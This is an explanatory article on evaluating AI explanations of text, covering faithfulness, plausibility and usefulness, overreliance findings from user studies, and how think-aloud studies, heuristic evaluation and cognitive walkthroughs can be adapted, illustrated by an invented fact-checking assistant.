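# Evaluating AI Explanations of Text with Think-Aloud Studies, Heuristic Evaluation and Cognitive Walkthroughs

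## What is being evaluated, and where the three methods come from

Explainable AI is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to show people why a model produced a particular output. Much of this work concerns text. For example, a classifier may sort complaints by urgency, or a language model may answer a medical question, and the system gives an explanation with the output. The person using the system then has to decide whether to act on the output. How well the explanation helps them depends on people as well as models, so measuring the model alone is not enough to evaluate it.

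Researchers in human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computer systems, have long tested whether other people can use a program that its designers find clear. Evaluating explanations poses a similar problem, and three of the field's methods now appear in advice on how to do it. In a think-aloud study, participants say what they are thinking while they work. In a heuristic evaluation, several experts separately check a design against a list of principles and rate the faults they find. In a cognitive walkthrough, evaluators go through a task and ask at each step whether a given kind of user would know what to do.

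### Three forms of explanation

An invented example helps to distinguish the forms. A fact-checking assistant receives the claim "Eastmere's last public library closed in 2025" and two pieces of evidence. Evidence 1 is a record that the library renewed its lease in March 2025. Evidence 2 is a report that the library closed in October 2025. The assistant answers False, with 62% certainty, because of the lease renewal in Evidence 1. Its explanation does not mention Evidence 2. Anyone who reads both can see that they are compatible, since a library can renew its lease and close later that year, and that the claim is probably true.

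A highlight explanation marks the words of the input said to have mattered most to the model's answer. Here it might colour "lease", "renewed" and "March 2025". The colours are based on numerical scores. The most common kind of highlight explanation gives each word or word fragment xᵢ of the input a score aᵢ, which estimates its importance to the answer (Sun, 2026, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*). One way to get the scores is to delete or mask a word and measure how much the model's output changes. Another is to calculate how sensitive the output is to small changes in the numbers that represent the word inside the model. A third, LIME, fits a simple model that imitates the complicated one on inputs similar to the one being explained. When the answer depends on a match between two passages, scores for separate words don't capture that match, so some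 methods score pairs of phrases. In Sun's example from FEVER, a public collection of fact-checking claims, the phrase "the most populous county in the USA" is paired with "Los Angeles County".

A written explanation justifies the answer in ordinary sentences, such as "The claim is false, because Evidence 1 shows a lease renewal in March 2025." *Rationalization for Explainable NLP* (Gurrapu, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from commonsense reasoning. The question is where a person getting ready for a long hike put the food, the options include a house and a backpack, and the explanation for "backpack" is that "a backpack is used to carry food and supplies". (The paper uses "rationale" both for such text and for passages extracted from the input.) Sun sorts the systems that produce written explanations by the order of their steps. Some first choose an answer ŷ given the input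 x and then write an explanation z given both x and ŷ, so the explanation comes too late to have shaped the answer. Others write z first and then choose ŷ given x and z. A third group learns to produce the two together.

A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. For the Eastmere claim, it might read: "The claim concerns a closure in 2025. The library had a new lease from March. A library with a new lease stays open. So the claim is false." Formally, this looks like the explanation-first order above, with a reasoning text r in place of z. But researchers introduced chains of thought mainly to make models more accurate at arithmetic and other problems with several steps, and using the text as an explanation is secondary. Although the reasoning comes before the answer, Sun notes that a coherent chain may still rationalise an answer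 that other factors produced.

### Three qualities

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the model's answer. Suppose the assistant's training data contained many false claims with the word "last", and that this word caused it to answer False. The sentence about the lease would then be unfaithful, even though the renewal happened. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly, for example by removing the highlighted words and checking whether the answer changes.

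Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. The lease explanation is plausible because it cites a source and a date and draws an inference that many people would draw. Researchers usually measure plausibility by asking people to rate explanations, or by comparing the words an explanation highlights with those that human annotators picked.

Usefulness, which Sun calls utility, is how much an explanation improves what people do. For example, one group of editors might see the Eastmere claim and the two pieces of evidence, while another group also sees the assistant's answer and explanation. If the second group rejects the true claim more often, the assistance has made their decisions worse, even if they liked it.

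A faithful explanation can do this kind of damage too. If the assistant did rely on the lease and pass over Evidence 2, its explanation is accurate about the model. An alert editor could use the omission to catch the mistake, but a hurried one would accept the answer. A faithful explanation is therefore not always useful, and in studies that measure several qualities at once, explanations that do well on one can do worse on another. Sun compared three kinds of highlight explanation and found that the kind that links phrases did best on most properties, but with a trade-off between one aspect of faithfulness and agreement with human annotators.

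How plausible an explanation seems can also differ from how useful it is. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) compared participants who received explanations they could act on, placebo explanations with no real content, or no explanations. The actionable explanations significantly raised people's scores on the task, although not every comparison with the group that had no explanation reached significance. The closing questionnaire showed no significant differences between the groups. With only the questionnaire, researchers might have concluded that empty explanations are as good as informative ones. Many participants did not think the task important enough to need explanations, which may explain this gap between scores and opinions, so it may not appear in other settings. The result is still a good reason to record what people do as well as what they think of the text.

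### Where the three methods come from

Think-aloud comes from experimental psychology, where behaviourists had long distrusted people's reports about their own minds. In 1923, Karl Lashley allowed that introspection might serve as a preliminary survey, but wanted objective measurement to follow. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) replied that critics had lumped together very different kinds of report. They argued that people hold the information they are attending to in short-term memory and put it into words when they think aloud. On this account, what people say during a task is evidence of what they have in mind at that moment. Their later answers about motives or general strategy are less reliable, because they often have to infer information they never attended to.

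In their example, an experimenter asks a problem-solver whether they used subgoals. Answering "yes, I used them" is weak evidence, since a person could say that without remembering anything. The evidence is much stronger if the person immediately names particular subgoals that are relevant to the problem and consistent with the rest of the solution. The same caution applies to asking readers whether they understood an explanation.

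Ericsson and Simon wanted finer-grained data for theories of how people think. Software developers took up thinking aloud to find faults in their products, though few did at first. In *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces*, Nielsen and Molich (1990) cited a survey in which 6% of Danish companies with software projects used the method, and none used any other empirical or formal evaluation.

That figure was part of their case for a cheaper method. They observed that most evaluation in industry already consisted of someone looking at an interface and giving an opinion. Published guidelines could have made those opinions more systematic, but the collections contained about a thousand rules and intimidated developers. Nielsen and Molich cut the list to nine principles, short enough to teach in a single lecture. They held that a good interface has a simple and natural dialogue, uses the user's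 language, requires users to remember little, behaves consistently, gives feedback, marks its exits clearly, offers shortcuts, has good error messages and prevents errors. They tried the method on four small systems, including a Danish videotex service and two telephone menus, with students and computer professionals as evaluators. On average, one person found between 20% and 51% of the known problems, depending on the system, and the pooled findings of three to five people included many more. They still advised developers to supplement the method with others, such as thinking aloud.

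The cognitive walkthrough grew out of a psychological theory of how people learn a system by exploring it. Lewis, Polson, Wharton and Rieman proposed the method in 1990, and *Cognitive Walkthroughs* (Polson, Lewis and colleagues, 1992) presented it as a theory-based way to evaluate interfaces. It resembles the structured walkthroughs that software engineers use to find defects, but the evaluator follows the user's goals and knowledge. It was originally meant for machines that people walk up to and use without training, such as cash dispensers and airport information kiosks. An evaluator typically asks questions such as whether someone who wants to set an alarm clock will connect that goal with a button labelled "time".

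In *Applying Cognitive Walkthroughs to More Complex User Interfaces*, Wharton, Bradford and colleagues (1992) described using cognitive walkthroughs on three large systems, including a graphical front end for the Unix operating system and a design tool for circuit boards. Each team spent 6 to 15 hours on two to seven tasks, which covered a small fraction of what the system could do. Wharton and colleagues called their evidence anecdotal and concluded that the method needed refinement before it could succeed in industry.

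By then, Jeffries, Miller and colleagues (1991) had already compared the methods directly in *User Interface Evaluation in the Real World*. Four groups evaluated the same software product before its release, each using a different method (heuristic evaluation, written guidelines, cognitive walkthrough or usability testing). Heuristic evaluation by several interface specialists found the most serious problems with the least effort, along with many minor ones. Because the study used one product and one group per method, the result may be due as much to the specialists as to the technique.

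### How language research came to borrow them

Gurrapu and colleagues introduced the three methods to the literature on explaining language systems by recommending them. Their survey covered 33 papers, published between 2007 and early 2022, in which extracted or written explanations played a main part. Fifteen of the papers included some evaluation by people. The share varied by topic. For example, three of the four papers on commonsense reasoning included it, compared with two of the five on reading comprehension. Most of these evaluations were done on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where researchers pay crowd workers for small tasks, and consisted of ratings or annotations. Gurrapu and colleagues thought this neglected usability and the user's intentions, and they called for evaluation by experts as well.

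They then turned to usability research, where a 2010 article by Hwang and Salvendy on how many people an evaluation needs had treated think-aloud, heuristic evaluation and cognitive walkthrough as widely used methods. Of the three, they recommended think-aloud, which they expected could be more effective for explanations of language systems. They did not run a study comparing the three methods on the same explanations, and the recommendation takes up a few sentences near the end of a long survey.

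Few papers on explainable AI evaluate explanations with people, although estimates of how few vary widely. The lowest comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. With a professional librarian, they found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in Scopus, a large bibliographic database. Only 253 had terms in the title or abstract that suggested evaluation by people. Three readers scored each of these, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the remaining 237 reported some kind of human study. Those 128 papers are 0.7% of the full set.

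The figure is probably too low. The search looked for a word such as "human" or "user" just before one such as "test", "feedback" or "interview". The list did not include "study", so the search would have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned only "a user study". Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold undercount would put the share at only 7%.

A newer count, made with a different procedure, is somewhat higher still. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model answer twenty yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explanation papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. About 11% of the papers claimed a user study, and 56% claimed a test of faithfulness. The procedure records only what papers claim, and it was checked on just 25 answers, with the model and the researchers agreeing on 88% of them. In a smaller sample from the 2025 meeting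 of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main conference for language research, about a fifth of the papers claimed a user study. Language researchers may therefore involve people more often than machine-learning researchers in general, but most of their explanation papers claim no user study.

Including human participants also doesn't guarantee a good evaluation. Thirteen of the 128 studies that Suh and colleagues counted did not report how many people took part. Many studies asked little more than whether participants found the system explainable, or had them choose between the new method and an obviously worse alternative, which measures plausibility at best.

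Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. About 12% had checked the explanations with a user study, and 44% said they had not known how to check explanation quality. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 people who work on explaining language systems. About 73% expressed low satisfaction with the methods they had, and the practitioners named judging the quality of explanations as a key challenge. These samples are small and partly self-selected, so the percentages are rough, but participants in both studies reported difficulty judging explanation quality.

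### How explanations differ from an ordinary interface

All three methods need some adaptation before they can address that complaint, because the fact-checking assistant writes new text for every claim, while an ordinary program's display mostly stays the same. One of the designs that Nielsen and Molich tested, an imaginary telephone directory service, fitted on a single page, and 77 people could examine the same screen and messages. An evaluator who notices that the Eastmere explanation omits a piece of evidence cannot tell from that one case whether the omission is an accident or a regular fault, and has to decide which other outputs to look at.

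The text can also be wrong. In a cognitive walkthrough, evaluators write down the correct action for each step before they ask whether a user would find it. Nobody disputes what the correct action is for an alarm clock. The correct action for a user reading the Eastmere answer is to disagree with the assistant, but evaluators can know this only if they have read both pieces of evidence themselves. Nielsen and Molich's nine principles help little here because none of them covers whether the words on the screen are true.

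Worse, a wrong explanation can persuade. When someone completes a task smoothly, the evaluator can usually count that in the design's favour, but an editor might read the assistant's sentence about the lease, understand every word, and mark a true claim as false without hesitating. Sun warns that unfaithful explanations can give people unjustified confidence and hide a model's failures. Using ordinary language does not solve the problem. Gurrapu and colleagues recommend written explanations as intuitive and accessible to non-experts, but Suh and colleagues point out that even short texts in a reader's own language often confuse people.

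In a fact-checking study in Sun's thesis, participants generally regarded the evidence as the most reliable source, and an editor who opens Evidence 2 will catch the mistake. But if evaluators checked only whether the explanation is clear, they would still pass it. To find the fault, they need to include cases where they already know the model's answer is wrong, and record whether people followed it.

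## Choosing the question, the task and the participants

Evaluators have to decide what they want to learn from cases where the assistant is wrong before they collect them. A design team may reasonably want people to understand the explanations, trust them and find them useful, but evaluators can't observe any of these directly, so each needs its own measure.

### Turning the aim into measurements

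The easiest way to measure understanding is to ask people whether they understand, typically with a questionnaire item such as "I can predict how the model will behave." In *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a 2025 Schloss Dagstuhl seminar, Stumpf, Teso and Daly call what this measures perceived understanding. To measure actual understanding, evaluators have to find out about a participant's mental model, which is the person's own picture of how the system works and when it fails. Mental models can be shallow or deep, and a shallow one can be enough. For example, people can drive a car without knowing how to repair it.

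An editor using the fact-checking assistant would benefit greatly from knowing that it sometimes overlooks evidence, but doesn't need to know how the model represents words. An evaluator can test whether editors understand the assistant's behavior by asking them to predict its answer to a new claim or to describe the kinds of claim it gets wrong. The evaluator can also ask how confident they are, to identify people who are sure but mistaken.

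Trust is a person's stated attitude towards a system, and researchers usually score it with a questionnaire. Reliance is what the person does with the system's advice. An editor who is short of time may rely on an assistant they don't much trust. In the fact-checking experiment, Sun found only a weak correlation (r = 0.26) between participants' trust scores and how often they used the AI's explanation in their final decisions. The scores accounted for about 7% of the variation in use. Participants who used the underlying evidence tended to report lower trust.

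*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI advice at the right times. It defines overreliance as accepting wrong advice and underreliance as rejecting right advice. A trust score can't show either one, because a high score may be justified if the system is usually right.

To measure how useful an explanation is, evaluators compare how accurately people decide when they have the explanation and when they have only the model's answer. Comparing editors who have the assistant with editors who have only the evidence measures the value of the whole assistant, so if the assisted editors do better, the improvement may come from the answer alone.

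### A worked reliance table

In an invented example, two groups of editors each make 100 true-or-false decisions about the same claims. An AI assistant is right about 75 of the claims and wrong about 25. One group sees only the assistant's answers, and the other also sees its explanations.

| | Answer only | Answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed, of 75 | 66 (88%) | 69 (92%) |
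| Wrong answers followed, of 25 | 10 (40%) | 18 (72%) |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 81 | 76 |
| Mean trust score, from 1 to 5 | 3.4 | 4.1 |

An editor decides correctly by following a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. The first group makes 66 + 15 = 81 correct decisions, and the second makes 69 + 7 = 76. The explanations have made editors trust the answers more but decide less accurately. Someone who accepted every answer without reading anything would make 75 correct decisions, only one fewer than the second group.

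The result depends on how often the model is right. Let p be the model's accuracy, a the share of its right answers that people follow, and b the share of its wrong answers that they follow. When there are two possible answers, people's total accuracy is pa + (1 − p)(1 − b). Here the explanations raise a by 4 percentage points and b by 32, so total accuracy changes by 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 32 = −5 points. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right 95% of the time, the change would be 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 32 = +2.2 points. The explanations would then seem to help, although people would be just as bad at catching the model's errors. An evaluator should therefore report a and b separately, as well as total accuracy.

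To fill in such a table, evaluators need to know the correct answers and record each decision. Many studies also have participants decide alone first, then show them the advice and let them change their minds. Without the first decision, an evaluator cannot tell an editor who followed the assistant from one who already agreed with it. Chat logs are a poor substitute because, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out, they record what users say next but not most of their beliefs and later decisions.

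Some studies record only how often people agree with the model, and call that trust. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, had 752 people act as hiring managers and judge candidates from ratings of education and experience. Participants decided alone, saw the AI's recommendation, and decided again. In the second half, they also saw a rating of personality fit, which they knew the AI lacked. Final decisions in that half agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when it showed no reasoning and 81.7% when it showed extensive reasoning. The extra rating improved accuracy by 18.2 points without the reasoning and by 15.0 with it.

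Agreement is a form of reliance, so this experiment shows that visible reasoning can make people rely on a model when they know something it doesn't. The gain may also have been smaller partly because showing the reasoning had already made decisions slightly more accurate in the first half, which left less room to improve.

### Prediction tasks

Measuring understanding and measuring usefulness require different tasks. In a prediction task, participants guess what the model will answer, and they are correct if they match its output, even when that output is false. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives an example in which a model's answer is that dolphins swim, and its explanation is that all aquatic animals swim. A reader will expect it to answer that starfish swim too. If it doesn't, the explanation has given the reader a false mental model,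 even though the answer about dolphins was correct.

The standard design for text explanations goes back to Hase and Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). Some earlier tests had asked people to predict the model's output on the same items that were being explained. This can reveal the output, because a LIME explanation, for example, includes the predicted probability. Hase and Bansal kept the explained examples separate from the test items and measured how well people predicted before they saw any explanations. They also balanced the items that the model got right and wrong, so that participants could not succeed by working out the true answer, and they required a prediction for every item.

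Hase and Bansal's participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One of the models classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. In forward simulation, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its output for new reviews. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again. In counterfactual simulation, participants saw a review and the model's output, and predicted its output for an edited version of the review. In the second round, they also saw an explanation before predicting.

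Participants in the text task were right 62.7% of the time before they saw explanations. None of the five explanation methods changed that by more than four points, and no change was statistically significant. The margins of error were roughly 9 to 13 points, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. One method, which compares an input with a similar known case, did improve counterfactual predictions by 9.5 points when Hase and Bansal pooled the results for text with those for tables of personal data. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped them in the counterfactual test.

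Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, suspected that predicting a model's output was too hard a test for people who had seen only a handful of examples. Someone might learn a few of the factors that affect the output without being able to work out how they combine. Their 173 crowd workers worked with models that classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake, a task on which people do little better than chance. Participants first guessed the model's classification. They then had three minutes to edit the review to lower the model's confidence, while keeping the description of the stay the same. They saw highlights during training but not in the test rounds.

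No explanation improved people's guesses, but some helped them more than others to edit reviews so that the model became less confident. With BERT, a neural language model, participants who had trained without explanations lowered its confidence by 9.2 points in the test rounds. Those who had trained with LIME highlights lowered it by 6.1 points, which was not a significant difference. The largest drop, 23.6 points, came from participants who had trained with highlights from a simpler model that imitated BERT, along with lists of the words that most strongly suggested a genuine or a fake review. Knowing which words generally influenced the model seems to have helped more than seeing which words mattered in particular reviews. Such knowledge is useful for finding a model's weaknesses, but the result does not show that readers would judge reviews any better.

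Prediction tests of language models have since produced similar results. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no follow-up questions, first without and then with its explanation of an earlier answer. Mean confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain of about 14 correct predictions in 700 that could easily be chance. Participants also wrote down their reasons. They did well when the explanation stated a criterion that applied to the new question, but some abandoned a correct guess because of a persuasive detail that was irrelevant.

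Prediction works best when the model has few possible answers. Someone who knows that a news summary should include the key event can predict that a summary of an opening ceremony will mention the ceremony, but not how it will be worded. For free text, evaluators need a narrower question, such as whether the summary will mention a particular fact.

### Decision tasks

In a decision task, participants make their own decision with the model's help, and they are correct if they match the truth. An editor who reads the evidence carefully could do this well without being able to predict the assistant's verdicts. An editor who has noticed that the assistant rejects almost every claim containing the word "last" could predict its verdict on such a claim and still not know whether the library closed. If the aim is to help editors publish correct verdicts, the study should have them make verdicts.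 Developers looking for faults may learn more from prediction or editing tasks.

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, used a decision task to compare explanations of answers to questions about short texts. Each of their 136 participants judged whether eight answers were correct, and half of the answers were wrong. Some participants saw highlights that other people had made, some saw highlights from standard algorithms, some saw written explanations, and some saw no explanation. All of them believed that the answers and any explanations came from an AI.

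Participants rated the human highlights as more helpful than the machine ones, by up to 1.2 points on a five-point scale, but their judgements were no more accurate with them. They were right 72% of the time with human highlights, 81% with the lowest-rated machine highlights and 79% with none. The differences between the highlight conditions were not significant, and some groups had only 15 people, so this does not show that the lowest-rated highlights were better. But people can clearly prefer one kind of highlight without performing visibly better with it.

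Most errors came from accepting wrong answers. Across all conditions, people accepted about 95% of the right answers and 48% of the wrong ones. Those who trusted the AI more tended to perform worse (r = −0.38). Because half the answers were wrong, suspicion was bound to help, and the correlation might shrink or reverse with a more reliable model.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, ran this kind of test with chains of thought. They gave hard entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry to five groups of 25 people, who could follow an argument in these subjects but mostly could not solve the problems. Again, half the model's answers were wrong. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw one type of explanation, which was either the chain of thought, a summary of it, a written explanation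 in favour of the answer, or a written explanation with arguments on both sides. The last column of the table gives the share of responses that rated the explanation helpful for seeing how the AI had reached its answer.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | – |
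| Chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the chain | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

The explanation that people most often found helpful also led them to accept the most wrong answers. Compared with the bare answer, the chain of thought increased acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. These figures don't really support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that chains of thought, too, persuade people whether or not the answer is right. The two-sided explanation looks best for catching errors, but each acceptance figure is based on only about 100 judgements, so gaps of a few points may be due to chance.

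The study also shows why evaluators should state the denominator of each percentage they report. Palod and colleagues define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. This share was lower with the one-sided explanation than with the bare answer (43.9% against 47.3%), because people accepted so many more right answers when they saw the explanation. But they also accepted a larger share of the wrong answers.

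### Whom to recruit

Most of what researchers know about reliance comes from novices, who took part in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Novices are the right participants for a product that the public will use. They can show whether the wording is clear and whether they notice a contradiction. To find out whether an explanation of a diagnosis leaves out an important symptom, evaluators need domain experts working on realistic cases.

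The most important factor is whether participants can check the answer themselves. In the exam study, when participants said they knew the solution to a problem straight away, those who saw only the answer judged it correctly 80.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who saw the two-sided explanation. When participants thought they might solve the problem with more time, the answer-only group judged correctly 47.4% of the time and the explanation group 64.0%. These subgroups are small, but testing people who already know the answers could mislead a team whose readers don't. Editors should therefore test the fact-checking assistant on claims they haven't researched.

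Model developers are convenient participants, and often the first people to judge an explanation. Mangold, Zietz and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems*, reviewed 65 user studies and found none whose participants were AI experts, meaning people who design the algorithms. Developers instead judge explanations informally, by looking at a few highlights and deciding that they make sense. Pafla and colleagues noticed that they had done this before their study, approving of machine highlights that matched the words they would have chosen and feeling disappointed by the rest. This kind of check measures only how plausible an explanation seems to people who already know what the system is supposed to do.

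Developers can also know too little. Practitioners told Dhaini and colleagues that explanations which seemed meaningful to them could be unclear to clients and project partners. One example was an engineer without medical training trying to interpret explanations of a model's decisions about medical texts. The practitioners wanted explanations that suit each group's needs and knowledge. These accounts don't directly compare developers' and users' judgments of the same explanations, so they don't show how much those judgments would differ. They are still reason enough not to use developers as substitutes for editors or patients.

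Developers are the right people to study when explanations are meant to improve the model. Stumpf and colleagues recommend choosing measures according to the explanations' purpose. For model improvement, they would test whether people improve the model more with explanations than without them, and they give less weight to end users' satisfaction. Domain experts can help spot errors before release, while users and auditors become involved afterwards. For an audit, they would check whether the auditor understands the system and whether the explanations are faithful, consistent for similar inputs and available for as many cases as possible. They consider reliance irrelevant to an audit. That seems too narrow for a system like the fact-checking assistant, since an auditor would surely want to know if its explanations led editors to reject true claims. The recommendations came from discussions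 among specialists, who had not tested them.

### Matching the method to the question

The three usability methods are useful for finding out what is wrong with an explanation, or why people follow it when they shouldn't, but none of them can replace a comparison between groups. Heuristic evaluation and cognitive walkthrough involve no users, so they cannot measure trust or reliance. A think-aloud study can record both, but it usually has too few participants to show whether an explanation improves accuracy.

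A realistic sample from a good model may contain too few wrong answers for any of the three methods, so evaluators can add more, as the decision studies above did. If they do, they should not present total accuracy in the study as an estimate of accuracy in everyday use. To estimate that, they can put the two measured shares into the formula above with the model's real accuracy, though participants who see many errors may become more suspicious than usual.

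| Method | Question it can answer | Stage | Use of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic evaluation | What faults can experts see in the explanation, such as missing evidence or hidden uncertainty? | As soon as there are sample outputs | Give evaluators the correct answers and ask whether the explanation would help a reader notice the error |
| Cognitive walkthrough | Would a given kind of reader know what to do at each step, such as opening Evidence 2? | Once the steps of the task are settled, before recruiting users | Include tasks in which the correct action is to reject the model's answer |
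| Think-aloud | What do readers take the explanation to mean, and why do they follow or reject the answer? | With a working version and its intended readers, before a larger comparison or to explain its results | Mix right and wrong answers without saying which is which, and record each decision along with what people say |

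## Running a heuristic evaluation of explanations

Inspecting explanations takes more preparation than inspecting menus. Before the evaluators start, the team has to determine which sample answers are wrong and add some principles of its own to the published ones.

### The procedure

The team first chooses its principles. Evaluators can work with perhaps ten, but in a talk at the 2025 Dagstuhl seminar, Speith reported that researchers had proposed nearly 250 properties for judging explainable AI, across 160 publications. It helps to attach a question to each principle. *Recommending Usability Improvements with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) does this for a language model that inspects screens, pairing the principle of user freedom with the question "Can users easily undo or exit unwanted actions". Human evaluators need such questions too, since "visibility of system status" could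 mean several things when the output is a paragraph of text. In *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019) required each guideline to start with a verb, run to about three to ten words and contain no conjunctions, so that designers could tell whether a product followed it.

Next, the team chooses the outputs. For the fact-checking assistant, it might take 24 claims already known to be true or false, 12 that the assistant answered correctly and 12 that it got wrong. Both halves should include answers given with low certainty, cases with conflicting evidence and some very long explanations, in which a weak step is easy to miss. Someone who won't take part in the inspection then writes a key that gives the correct answer for each claim and the passage that establishes it. At three minutes for each output and its evidence, reading the sample takes 72 minutes.

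Three to five evaluators work separately, so that one person's early remarks don't influence the others. For each fault, they write down the output, the words at issue, the principle and the likely effect on a reader. The entry should be specific enough for a developer to repair the fault, so instead of "Confusing explanation" an evaluator might write "Output 7 gives the lease as the reason and leaves out the report of the closure, so an editor who reads only the explanation has no cause to doubt the answer." The form needs separate boxes for "this principle does not apply" and "I found no example". When Amershi and colleagues tested their guidelines, participants chose "does not apply" 73 times because they couldn't find an example, and another 20 times for cases that were really violations.

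When everyone has finished, the team merges the lists. The same fault often appears under several principles, as it did in *Recommending Usability Improvements with Multimodal Large Language Models*, where the model checked one principle at a time. The team can treat two entries as one fault if a single repair would remove both.

Each evaluator then rates every fault on the merged list, including the ones they missed, without seeing the others' ratings. The usual severity scale runs from 0 to 4:

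- 0: not a fault
- 1: cosmetic, worth repairing if there is time
- 2: minor
- 3: major, and a high priority
- 4: so serious that the team should repair it before release

Evaluators consider how often a fault occurs, how much harm it does and whether people can get round it once they know about it. With explanations, harm has to include wrong decisions. Nielsen (1994), in *Enhancing the Explanatory Power of Usability Heuristics*, classed a problem as serious if it was likely to cause major delays or stop people completing their task. That definition would not cover an explanation that leads an editor to a quick but wrong verdict.

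The written report lists the faults in order of severity, with an example of each, the number of sampled outputs it affects and a suggested repair. TU Graz's *Heuristic Evaluation Report* (2026), a template for students, starts with a summary of 300 to 500 words for senior managers, on the assumption that they will read nothing else. If the assistant's explanations are leading editors to wrong verdicts, that finding belongs in the summary, ahead of any remarks about colours and labels.

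### Nielsen's principles applied to explanations

Most teams start from Nielsen's principles. To revise the list he and Molich published in 1990, he collected 101 principles from seven existing sets and rated, from 0 to 5, how well each one explained each of 249 usability problems from 11 earlier projects. He then looked for groups of principles whose ratings rose and fell together. The seven largest groups accounted for only 30% of the variation, and he would have needed 53 to account for 90%. He kept those seven and added two more, on recovering from errors and on simple visual design. The familiar list of ten also includes help and documentation, from his older set.

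The nine principles have a practical basis, but Nielsen did all the rating himself. He also left open whether principles that explain known problems are good for finding new ones. His projects had text-based, graphical and telephone interfaces, which are very different from a model that justifies its own answers. Six of the nine principles still apply to explanations if evaluators interpret them somewhat loosely.

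| Principle | Question to ask about an explanation |
|---|---|
| Match between system and the real world | Does it use words that the intended reader would use? |
| Visibility of system status | Can the reader see how certain the system is and which sources it used? |
| Help users recognise, diagnose and recover from errors | If the answer is wrong, does the reader have what they need to notice? |
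| Aesthetic and minimalist design | Would the reader lose anything if this sentence were gone? |
| Consistency and standards | Do the same words and colours mean the same thing in every explanation? |
| Recognition rather than recall | Can the reader see the evidence next to the sentence that relies on it? |

Two of these questions go well beyond what Nielsen meant. He used "status" to mean things like whether the system had received a command and how far it had got. Certainty is a natural extension, but a displayed figure of 62% helps only if about 62% of the answers with that figure are correct, and 24 outputs are too few to check that. He wrote the principle about errors for error messages, which appear when a program has detected an error. The fact-checking assistant has detected no error when it rejects the Eastmere claim, so the explanation has to let the editor catch a mistake without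 any warning.

The minimalist design heuristic needs the most care. In Nielsen's wording, every extra piece of information competes with the relevant ones and makes them less visible. A strict evaluator might therefore praise the Eastmere explanation for its brevity, although an honest version would be longer because it would mention Evidence 2. Cutting a chain of thought can also remove the step where a reader could spot the error. Content is needless only if it would not affect the reader's decision.

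The other three principles don't apply well to explanations. User control (such as undoing an action) and efficiency (such as shortcuts for experts) apply to the panel around the explanation, but hardly to the text in it. An explanation can't prevent errors in an answer the model has already given, and Amershi and colleagues point out that errors are so common in AI systems that designers can't reliably prevent them anyway. They add that consistency is also hard to achieve reliably, because an AI system may respond differently to the same text at different times. Evaluators can insist on stable labels and colours, but not on identical wording.

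Neither the 1990 list nor the revised one covers whether the text is true. "Match between system and the real world" concerns familiar words, concepts and conventions, so an explanation that gives a wrong reason in perfect newsroom English satisfies it. Questionnaires can have the same gap. The satisfaction scale in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) includes items on whether an explanation is satisfying, has sufficient detail and seems complete, and readers could give a false explanation full marks on all three.

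A team can fill part of the gap by adding two principles, such as "State only what the sources support" and "Mention the strongest evidence against the answer". Evaluators can check both against the key, but they can't check faithfulness by reading, because the sentence about the lease would look the same whether or not the lease had produced the answer. They should record faithfulness as untested, so that nobody takes an inspection that found no problems as evidence for it.

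### Lists made for AI and for explanations

Several teams have written heuristics specifically for AI, and Amershi and colleagues tested theirs the most thoroughly. They gathered 168 recommendations from industry guidance, articles and research papers, and grouped them into 35 concepts. They dropped concepts that were too vague to design for (such as "build trust"), too specific or not particular to AI, which left 20. Eleven members of the team tried these on 13 products, then merged, split and removed some to arrive at 18. Two of them directly concern explanations: "Make clear how well the system can do what it can do" and "Make clear why the system did what it did".

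Next, 49 practitioners each examined an AI feature in one of 20 products and looked for places where it followed or violated each guideline. After the team removed duplicates and misunderstandings, 785 judgements remained, including 313 cases where a product followed a guideline and 277 violations. The guideline about explaining why was among the most often violated. Some products gave no reason, and others gave a poor one. For example, a navigation app called a route the best without stating its criteria.

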